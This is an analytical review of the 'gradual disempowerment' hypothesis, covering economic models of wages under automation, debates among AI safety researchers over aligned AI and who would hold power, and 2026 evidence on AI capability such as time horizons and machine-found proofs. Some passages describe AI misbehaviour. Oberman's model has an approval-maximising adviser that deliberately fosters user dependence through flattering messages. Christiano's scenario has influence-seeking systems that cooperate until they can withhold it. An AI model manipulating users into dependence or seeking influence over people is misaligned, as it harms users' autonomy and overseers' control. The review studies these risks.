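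Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the endpoint of this process. He assumes that AI can do every economically valuable job and that computing power grows without limit. Employers will then pay a worker no more than the cost of the computing that would replace her. Average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, so workers are not disempowered in absolute terms. But they are disempowered in relative terms, because wages level off while output grows with the supply of computing, and labour's share approaches zero.

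His figures also suggest that a program that could do any job would not take every job until companies had built enough machines to run it. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, and software may need far less computing power than a brain does.

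In Restrepo's model, nothing essential runs out. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) add resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, and find that growth can stall and wages can collapse, which is much closer to absolute disempowerment.

### What "incremental" means

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires highly capable AI, even if that capability arrives gradually. Kulveit and colleagues write that people would lose their influence to "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", including decision-making, art and companionship. They conclude that this could happen without "any single transformative advance", and the word "incremental" in the paper's subtitle, which refers to "incremental AI development", describes only the pace. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI tokens, also interprets the hypothesis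 as AI outcompeting people nearly everywhere.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process needs no deliberate "or even agentic action by AIs", only people and institutions following their own incentives. This phrase is similarly easy to misread, because it rules out only the need for intentional agency. The AI systems still have functional agency and a good deal of autonomy, since in the economy the paper describes they invest, hire and buy with little supervision.

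Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the danger with a curve, adapted from Korinek and Suh's simulations, on which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, every job consists of many small tasks that differ in how much computation they take, and machines can do all the tasks below a rising threshold. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can contribute. Automation therefore makes workers more valuable at first, because cheap machine work becomes plentiful while the work that only people can do stays scarce.

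The reversal comes when too few of those tasks are left. In the simplest form of the model, a machine and a person are equally good at any task that both can do. Suppose all the machines together can do three times as much work as all the people. While machines can perform fewer than three-quarters of the tasks, people are scarce and earn a premium. Just beyond that point, almost a quarter of the tasks still require people, but that isn't enough to keep everyone busy. Some people have to compete with machines, so everyone's wage drops to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

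The collapse in wages may not last. If investors build enough machines to do nine times as much work as people, the turning point rises to 90% of tasks, and workers may become scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate a similar case, in which AI automates a large part of office work in a burst but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages fall sharply and later recover. They stay down if the tail is too thin, or if machines can eventually do every task, which takes 20 years in the baseline scenario and five in the aggressive one. Wages could therefore slump well before AI can do everything, but they would stay down only if very little remained for people to do.

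### If AI stopped short

Suppose AI stopped improving when it could do most office work but could not nurse the sick, repair a sewer or negotiate a treaty. The argument's claims about how people influence society today and how trouble spreads from one system to another would still be true. Companies could still use AI to exploit bad incentives, and employers would rely less on human work than they do now. But the conclusion that people would be disempowered wouldn't follow, because nurses and plumbers could still bring the country to a halt by refusing to work.

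People could lose a good deal of influence even without autonomous AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If the humans in those teams mostly relay the assistant's suggestions, and the teams win because they are faster, then important work can drift away from human values even though a person still approves it.

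People might also lose the skills they would need to take work back. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates this loss and finds that it happens suddenly. On the model's scale, human skill stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, but falls to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about any real profession, but the simulation illustrates how dependence could become hard to undo while machines are still imperfect.

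Societies could also choose to stall automation. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs" that people reserve for humans, such as priest and judge, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo lists judicial work among the work an economy might leave to people because growth doesn't depend on it. For Kulveit and colleagues, human judges and officials help tie a state to its citizens, so some of the jobs that economists find easiest to spare from automation are among those that matter most to the disempowerment argument.

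In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of gradual scenarios, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume uninterrupted technical progress and consider only feedback that makes matters worse. The objection about progress is fair, since the argument needs AI to keep improving until people have little left to offer. But Jedlička somewhat overstates the point about feedback. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI and other ways people might push back, although they mostly explain why these could fail.

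### Arguments that ask less of AI, and more

Other structural arguments start from much weaker technology. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, includes a story about a program that predicts whether the police will arrest someone within the next year. Employers use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them start to steal. The police use the same program, so they watch the unemployed more closely, and the extra arrests seem to confirm the predictions. The program needs no autonomy and only moderate accuracy. The problem would be familiar to Selbst and colleagues, but the story ends with one group excluded rather than all of humanity.

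Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that such harms can accumulate into catastrophe. She contrasts the familiar "decisive" scenario, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some shock brings it down. In her example, set in 2040, forged videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers exploit household appliances, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

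No single AI system in this story outsmarts humanity, and each might do only one thing well. But the systems are more capable than that suggests. In 2040, they maintain and improve themselves, which is one reason the promised new jobs never appear, and they help laboratories with little expertise develop deadlier pathogens.

Kasirzadeh also has to explain why people couldn't rebuild as they did after earlier collapses. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. This explains how damage would spread but not why it would be permanent. The accumulative view may be more useful for what it implies about the dispute. If she is right, the harms sociotechnical critics document are early stages of the catastrophe other researchers fear, and a regulator who ignored either group would miss part of the same process.

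*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, considers more capable systems. Trial and error can find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob decide whether he ought to, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of task. Companies, police forces and legislatures get better at improving whatever they can measure, using methods that people can't follow, and the measures stop tracking what people cared about. For example, the police might reduce complaints by suppressing them.

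Christiano's scenario doesn't require AI to beat people at everything. AI could excel at tasks with measurable results and be poor at the rest. But it has to be good enough, in enough institutions, that human judgement can no longer correct it. Christiano therefore requires somewhat less breadth of ability than Kulveit and colleagues do, and a slightly lower level of it.

Critch and Russell's other main story requires the broadest AI capabilities. Companies adopt a "management assistant" that recommends profitable decisions, managers find that it can do most of their work, and an engineering version begins to improve the software itself. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any human job more quickly and cheaply. Automated firms prefer to trade with one another because they can close deals faster. Eventually companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing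 form a closed loop, a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Its firms have no commercial reason to protect people, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Kulveit and colleagues say this scenario matches their own, but their argument does not require the closed loop, at least for relative disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably in a small corner of the economy.

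The scenario in the second half of Christiano's essay depends more on AI systems being cunning than on their having a broad range of abilities. He suggests that training may produce systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to get it. These systems make themselves useful until a war or natural disaster leaves people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation, and then they stop cooperating. To get that far, they need a detailed understanding of the world and the ability to outthink whoever tries to detect them. In both halves of the essay, Christiano assumes that developers have failed at intent alignment, an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues don't make.

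### An adviser that only talks

In most of these scenarios, people have let machines act for them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks what happens if they never do. The AI system in his model can only send messages, which the reader is free to ignore. He gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route by herself, even though the assistant never drove the car or changed where she wanted to go.

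The model keeps track of the driver's reliance, ε, which is the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the message directs with probability ε, and what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. Her reliance then changes according to a simple rule:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η measures how strongly a message encourages dependence. η is zero for a plain answer and high for a flattering message. The factor 1 − ε slows the growth of reliance as it approaches its maximum.

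Suppose developers have built the adviser to maximise the user's approval. A plain answer wins slightly more approval in the current round, but a message that builds dependence makes the user second-guess less and give higher ratings in every later round. In Oberman's numerical example, where reliance doesn't fade, such a message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units. It also raises reliance by up to 0.01, which raises approval by up to 0.01 units in each later round, with each round counting for 5% less than the one before. Sending the message in the first round adds about 0.097 units of later approval in a 15-round session, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is more.

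One extra round therefore changes the adviser's best policy, even though its software and reward stay the same. If the relationship never ended, the adviser would do best to send 64 of these messages, until about 47% of the user's behaviour followed its advice, and then give plain answers from then on.

A safety check on launch day would miss this, because reliance starts at zero and no single message can do much harm. Oberman finds that wiping the system's memory often enough removes the incentive to build dependence, and that a fixed ceiling on reliance limits how much control a person can lose from then on. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

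This adviser has almost no formal autonomy, since a person carries out every step. But it becomes more autonomous in practice as she stops checking its advice, just as the bank's program does when a loan officer signs everything. Users may gradually give a system autonomy that the company never decided to give it. This weakens one common reply to Kulveit and colleagues, that people will stay in charge as long as AI systems only make recommendations.

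Oberman goes further, concluding that "The dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence." That seems too strong. His proofs concern an adviser that follows the best possible policy for winning long-run approval, and finding that policy may take considerable capability. A real chatbot might never find it, or might learn part of it because users reward flattery. The driver would also have kept checking the directions if they had often been wrong, so an adviser needs some competence before people stop checking its advice.

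The model also simplifies the person. It leaves out the possibility that a driver infers from a detour that there is traffic ahead and chooses her own route. It measures her power by what she could still achieve if the adviser gave her the worst possible advice. By that standard, she loses power when she relies on excellent directions, even if she always arrives sooner. Many people would consider that worthwhile, while others would say that depending on someone's goodwill is already a loss of freedom.

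Oberman's results cover one person and one adviser, not a whole society. A ceiling on reliance works only if someone outside the conversation enforces it. Oberman acknowledges that the people who run institutions use these systems too, so the official who sets the ceiling may ask the same assistant how high it should be.

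## Does gradual disempowerment need misaligned AI?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that humanity could lose its influence even if developers solved intent alignment, meaning that they could build AI systems that reliably try to do what their developers and users want. Every system could serve its owner faithfully while the economy, culture and the state drifted away from what people want.

Several AI safety researchers doubt that humanity would gradually lose power if AI were aligned. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, gave detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes from a couple of days' reading. He argues that the most convincing versions of the hypothesis either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge of everyone else. He thinks all humans could in principle lose power even with aligned AI, but guesses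 that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

### The economy, culture and the state

Davidson accepts that human wages will disappear, but argues that the people who own the machines will still receive the profits and can let AI invest the money for them. If AI systems somehow earn wages, competition should push those wages down towards the cost of computing, because companies can quickly build more chips and run more systems. The systems would then have little left to save, and governments could tax their wages at more than 50%. Davidson expects such an economy to be very unequal, but sees no reason for humans as a group to lose control of it.

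Kulveit answered in the comments that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson pointed out that this is already true. Another participant explained that this dependence would matter more because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also doubts that ordinary people could keep a stake in an economy that changes so fast. His co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave an example in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Most people had no direct way to invest in Anthropic or xAI because both companies were private, though nobody had set out to exclude them.

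Another commenter on Davidson's post objected that such rules would keep out AI systems at least as firmly as people. The winners would be rich investors with good AI advice. The example therefore supports Davidson, since it shows how most people could fall behind but not how all of them could.

Davidson also bases his argument about culture on money. AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but people will choose what to pay for. He expects some to fall for content that exploits their weaknesses and visibly do badly, so others will copy the people who flourish. Kulveit thinks this has the causation backwards, because culture largely determines what people want. He points to anonymous accounts that people in India and Pakistan run to earn money from posting. He thinks these accounts influence right-wing discussion in the United States and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more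 than ten million times richer than the people running them.

Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that make culture. This reply is weaker than his argument about money. People already own the companies that produce clickbait, and Duvenaud observes that creators lose viewers when they make the longer, more useful work they would prefer to make. Giving each creator an obedient AI system wouldn't change what the audience clicks on.

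The two sides differ most over the state. Davidson agrees that governments may neglect their citizens once they no longer need their work, but he can't see how the people at the top would lose power as well. He estimates that a few dozen people control the dominant states and AI companies, and says truthful superintelligent assistants would warn them of any disaster. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed above ground, then collect the proceeds.

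Kulveit denies that a few dozen people control large states and corporations even today. In his view, the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than she directs it. If a government's AI systems obeyed the president personally, he argues, the United States would turn from a republic into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. If the systems served the state as a whole, no human would have any real power over them, and officials would rubber-stamp their decisions.

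Davidson wondered why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. Laws against dictatorship might stop them. A country that fears a coup has good reason to bar any single leader from redirecting its AI systems, but such a ban also makes the systems harder for anyone to correct. A legislature could still act if its members understood the problem and agreed on a remedy.

Even if Davidson is right that a few people would stay in charge, the outcome could still be bad. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that aligned AI could produce states more totalitarian and more stable than any before them. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) points out that a fully aligned system will pursue bad outcomes if the people it serves have thoughtless or malicious goals. A citizen with no job and no vote might not care whether a dictator or nobody controls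 the AI, but people who want to prevent either outcome need to know which is likelier. Spreading control of AI more widely would help defend against a dictator, but it might do nothing to prevent a gradual loss of human control.

### Honest advisers

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks good advice would solve most of the problem. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he proposes giving every person an AI representative that advises them and acts on their behalf. It would warn shareholders about to lose control of a company and voters about to lose control of a government. It could also copy strategies that made others rich. If AI-run funds prospered by buying robot factories, a retired nurse's representative could buy her a tiny stake in one, and her share of the world's wealth wouldn't have to shrink.

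People would need these representatives while they still had some power, and Greenblatt isn't sure they would arrive in time. To improve the odds, he wants AI companies to let other firms customise their models, so that those firms could compete to offer the version most loyal to its user.

A commenter under his post thought the timing could never work. As long as results depend on the skill of the person using the AI, a large corporation's legal team will beat a warehouse worker who has an assistant. Once assistants are so good that the user's skill doesn't matter, they can also do the worker's job, and she has nothing left to bargain with. A government could also require every representative to obey the law before its user, and then rewrite the law. Another commenter replied that powerful people aren't a single group, and that some would try to protect such a system while others tried to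 corrupt it.

A few days after Greenblatt's post, Kulveit (2025) replied in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He agrees that representatives would help, but points out that companies and governments would have them too. A citizen might have a cheap model while the company she was suing had the best one money could buy. Today she can sometimes outsmart a large company because it also relies on human brains, which aren't especially good at running a company. Information gets lost and decisions stall whenever many people have to coordinate. Moving to AI would therefore help the company more than it helped her. The company's systems could also share plans freely, while millions of personal representatives would all have different goals.

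Kulveit calls this a bet. His research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal strength bargain with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. His preferred remedy is a state committed to empowering its citizens, so he still has to explain how they would keep it on their side.

Advice also has limits. *Who's in Charge?* notes that someone can see reality accurately and act on her own values while the world around her still conflicts with those values. A voter still has only one vote even if her assistant correctly tells her that parliament has lost control of the ministries.

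### Can leaders agree to stop?

Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope but doubts that it will be enough, because people may fail to prevent a disaster even when they all see it coming. Many people saw the First World War coming, and their efforts to avoid it arguably made it more likely. Companies become more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone involved has seen it happen elsewhere. Governments might also keep the most capable and obedient systems for themselves and allow citizens only versions that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

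Duvenaud considers it an open question whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Better AI should help rivals understand one another and enforce agreements, but it should also help each of them pursue an advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he adds that people have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly, and that by the time AI makes coordination easy, they may have too little influence left to shape any agreement.

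Davidson thinks a few leaders could cooperate. He expects them to face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but loses the benefits of later cooperation. Suppose two governments each gain 3 units a year while both keep people in charge of their armies, and 1 unit a year once neither does. A government that hands its army to AI while the other holds back gains 5 units in the first year. Over three years it gains 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 units, compared with 9 if it had cooperated. Cheating is the better choice, however, if a single year's lead is enough to win permanently, because then there are no later rounds.

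Another co-author of the paper, apparently David Krueger, finds it easy to imagine leaders failing even if their AI is aligned. Some might knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI take over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest, who need power now to have any later. Leaders who want to cooperate also have to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously correct way to do it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that states that don't prioritise power are likely to lose influence to those that do, which could end in catastrophe even with aligned AI.

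Davidson had asked for concrete cases in which competition would overcome leaders' self-interest. The hundred-year deal is the best answer he got. But a leader who takes the deal may well keep her power for life, so it is a better explanation of how her successors would lose control than of how she would.

### How kings lost power

Kulveit uses the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, to show that income can formally belong to someone who doesn't control it. The authority descends from bodies that were collecting customs in the 13th century, when the king had a lot of say in what they collected and could spend the money himself. It still collects revenue in the king's name, but he now has almost no say. If future humans own the machine economy only as the king "owns" the tax revenue, Davidson's argument about profits fails.

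Duvenaud fears that people will end up as a "useless head of state" in an economy they don't understand. He cites the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. As far as he knows, they ended up slightly poorer while the country grew much richer. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would lose even a small permanent share of the machines' output.

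A participant in the discussion objected that kings hardly lost their power gradually and without conflict. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne with tighter limits on his power. James II was overthrown after he too clashed with Parliament, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way peacefully because they knew what could happen if they resisted. By analogy, AI systems would seize a few countries by force and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to the traditional picture of an AI takeover.

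The same critic found a better parallel in Voltaire. The French court read his attacks on privilege because hardly any defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. AI systems might similarly persuade people to give up power by producing the most entertaining arguments for doing so. But AI would also make witty writing cheap to produce. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content and their opponents paid for 99%, both sides might produce equally entertaining work, and audiences could choose the message they preferred.

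Someone else pointed out that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed. Nobles put up with a king because they needed somebody to settle their disputes, and they could remove him if he became too unpopular. When kings later gained nearly absolute power, that reason for having a king disappeared. This supports Kulveit's view that people can tell little from a title about who is in control.

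The objection about violence is strong, although kings lost some of their power peacefully. When George III became king in 1760, he gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed annual payment from Parliament. A more serious problem with the comparison is that kings lost their power to other people, including parliaments, ministers and eventually voters, who wanted it and organised to get it. For AI to repeat this, the systems would have to want power for themselves, which would normally count as misalignment. Otherwise everyone would have to lose power without anybody taking it, and the history of kings contains no clear example of that.

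In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' announcement of their paper, Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence as industry grew, and that people generally don't consider this a bad thing. He suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial ethical perspective. But the merchants and workers who gained from the aristocracy's decline were human, so most people can approve of it without being impartial between humans and machines.

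### Aligned with whom?

Much of this dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit offers a modest standard, under which an aligned system "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system met this standard. If "aligned" instead means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he accepts that the convincing scenarios involve misalignment. Systems that understood and served humanity's considered interests would presumably try to stop gradual disempowerment.

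The bank's loan program shows how much these standards differ. A program that obeys its developer rejects exactly the applicants the developer wanted it to reject. A program that serves the bank as an institution may go on maximising profit long after the directors who chose that goal have retired and nobody at the bank can explain its decisions. A program that served humanity's considered interests might rule out some of the bank's most profitable loans. Each program could fully meet its own standard, but only the last would give people much protection against gradual disempowerment.

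Davidson takes most seriously a case between these standards, in which AI doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve people either. In the strongest version he could construct, about 20 leading companies compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering systems that give unwelcome warnings. Eventually, people who want to compete have to use superintelligent systems that give them a tiny share of the value and divert more than 99% to the systems' own ends. Davidson found this more plausible than he had expected, but he doubts it would last, because people could set millions of AIs to work on alignment research, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human.

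Companies would also have to use whatever those researchers discovered. Krueger's main objection is that making AI safe may greatly reduce its performance, so that competition prevents companies from adopting a solution they already have. The harm depends on whether safety slows a company once or every year. Suppose two companies start out equal, and the careless one doubles in size every year. If the careful one stops growing for one month to get its AI right, its share of their combined size falls to about 49% and stays there. If care instead limits its growth to 90% a year, its share falls to 37% after ten years and 7% after fifty.

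People can disagree about control even when AI is aligned in the most demanding sense. Davidson argues that not handing decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and he compares human leaders in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare, and no competitors, could leave people with authority in name only, because it would treat their power to overrule it as a drawback. The two sides could agree on every detail of such a future and disagree only about whether it was a disaster. If people's considered interests include staying in charge, the system's goal is incomplete, but if only the results matter, people have lost nothing important.

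### What critics could still reject

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis does not need misaligned AI. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, strongly agrees with the paper and notes that it doesn't require AI systems to disobey or misunderstand their instructions, revolt or collude. The hypothesis therefore doesn't depend on machines that plot against people, the part of the story that sociotechnical critics most often mock.

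But the hypothesis still depends on assumptions about capability and autonomy. Mowshowitz thinks the paper should have openly stated one of them, that AI systems will increasingly act without an owner's direct control. A critic who considers today's agents unreliable has as much reason to reject that assumption as to reject a story about rogue machines.

Talk of power passing to AI can describe very different situations. If a few investors direct the machines, power has passed to the investors. Critics who accuse AI companies of consolidating power could accept that forecast but would object to calling it a transfer to AI. A ministry where officials approve whatever the system proposes is a harder case. Kulveit would say that no human there has any real control, while a critic would answer that the government bought the system and remains responsible for it. Both could be right, because a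 system can have functional agency while people remain responsible for it.

Power would pass to AI in a more literal sense if AI systems owned property and lobbied governments for themselves. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud says that denying AI systems legal personhood forever would be "very unstable" once they were the most productive beings. A critic can reply that legislators would still have to grant personhood, and that years of talk about artificial minds would make that easier. Krueger's greatest concern about the economy is similar. He worries that people will come to believe it is good to hand over as much power to AI as quickly as possible, an idea that critics of AI hype have argued against for years.

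## Which disputed claims has recent AI progress settled?

Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion depends on AI that can do almost everything people do, with little supervision. Many critics deny that today's products come close to that. In 2026 researchers learned a great deal about AI capability and autonomy, but mostly from software and mathematics, where success is easiest to check.

### How long a task can AI finish?

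In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring an AI system by its time horizon. If a system has a one-hour time horizon, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. This measure is more practical for an employer than an exam score, which doesn't show whether a model could do a day of somebody's work. The researchers did the study at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has updated the measurements since.

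METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A task that takes one person an hour and another four hours therefore counts as two hours. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that relates success to length. It has roughly this form:

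chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of finishing a half-hour task, a 50% chance for a two-hour task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour task.

An agent that succeeds half the time overall often gets the same result each time it repeats a given task, however. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

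Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They also found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

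The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error applied to the new tasks, the true figure could be 12 or 62 hours instead of 27. But at the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

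The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) also questions whether equal multiples of time are equal steps in difficulty. Fithian finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, when models had already passed 30 minutes.

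The more serious limit is that the tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and mostly involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR likens the people it times to new hires, who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to work such as driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, which it expects to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

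These results refute any claim that AI agents can't do substantial technical work or have stopped improving at it. They provide much less evidence about whether the bank's program could replace a loan officer, who has to deal with colleagues, anxious applicants and inconsistent accounts.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics is a stricter test of whether models can do anything new. In September 2026, Gebru and Bender argued in *「超知能」近づく？*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the summer's mathematical breakthroughs looked less novel once experts examined them. Within weeks, AI companies published results that are much harder to dismiss.

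On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That means the model solved or made progress on about 9% of these previously unsolved problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found machine-checkable proof code in about 45% of the manuscripts.

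One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. OpenAI supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks each step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction.

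Solutions to two more famous problems followed. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an open question since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no formula-like procedure with a manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large table of numbers, although one can compute the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson reported that both proofs came with Lean versions. On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The technology site GeekRadar reported that Lean had checked the main result.

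People can accept a proof that passes such a check without trusting the companies, so these results settle one disputed claim more firmly than any benchmark does. They refute the prediction that language models would fail on unfamiliar problems, which is one thing people mean by calling the models parrots. A system that could only rearrange familiar material would not have found these results.

Bender (2024) wrote that "What's not in the training data can't be 'learned' by the model." As a claim about capability, this is now false, because the proof of an open problem couldn't have been in the training data. But Bender was writing about meaning, which mechanical proof checkers like Lean neither test nor understand.

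The proofs also give only limited support to forecasts about other work. A computer can check an attempted proof immediately, so developers can train a model on an enormous number of attempts. A bank has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### When nobody can mark the answer

METR's November tests included open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Developers find this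 training harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", said he wasn't surprised by the poor results on open-ended tasks.

Agents' performance also varies between tasks within a single company. OpenAI published detailed figures on its researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An outsider might expect the same person to do both technical jobs.

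The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit forecasts based on METR's time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares tests with real work at a higher standard, 80% success. Extrapolating from test results gave the best models of early September a horizon of 26.7 hours at that standard. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which puts the horizons for real work at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

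Part of the gap may come from differences in the tasks. METR mostly uses tasks that a person has completed, but a researcher may ask an agent to do something that turns out to be impossible. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 80% of them. Naam discusses this objection and another, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of those he examined. Neither does much to justify leaving an agent unsupervised on ordinary work, since that work includes impossible requests too.

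The critics' claim that AI products don't work as advertised still holds for many products and tasks, especially where reliability matters, but not as a general verdict on the technology. Progress has been faster than most people expected, which favors the structural-risk researchers, but no test has yet shown the breadth of capability that permanent human disempowerment would require.

### How long do agents work alone?

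A time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it would take a person, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for 27 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in about five and a half hours.

Reports from inside AI companies are better evidence of autonomy. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported that by November the company's agents were finishing 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Udinmwen writes that the agents do this without human help, and that some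 researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. OpenAI sells such agents and has an interest in making them look capable, but a company that wanted only to impress would be unlikely to publish a failure rate of 75%.

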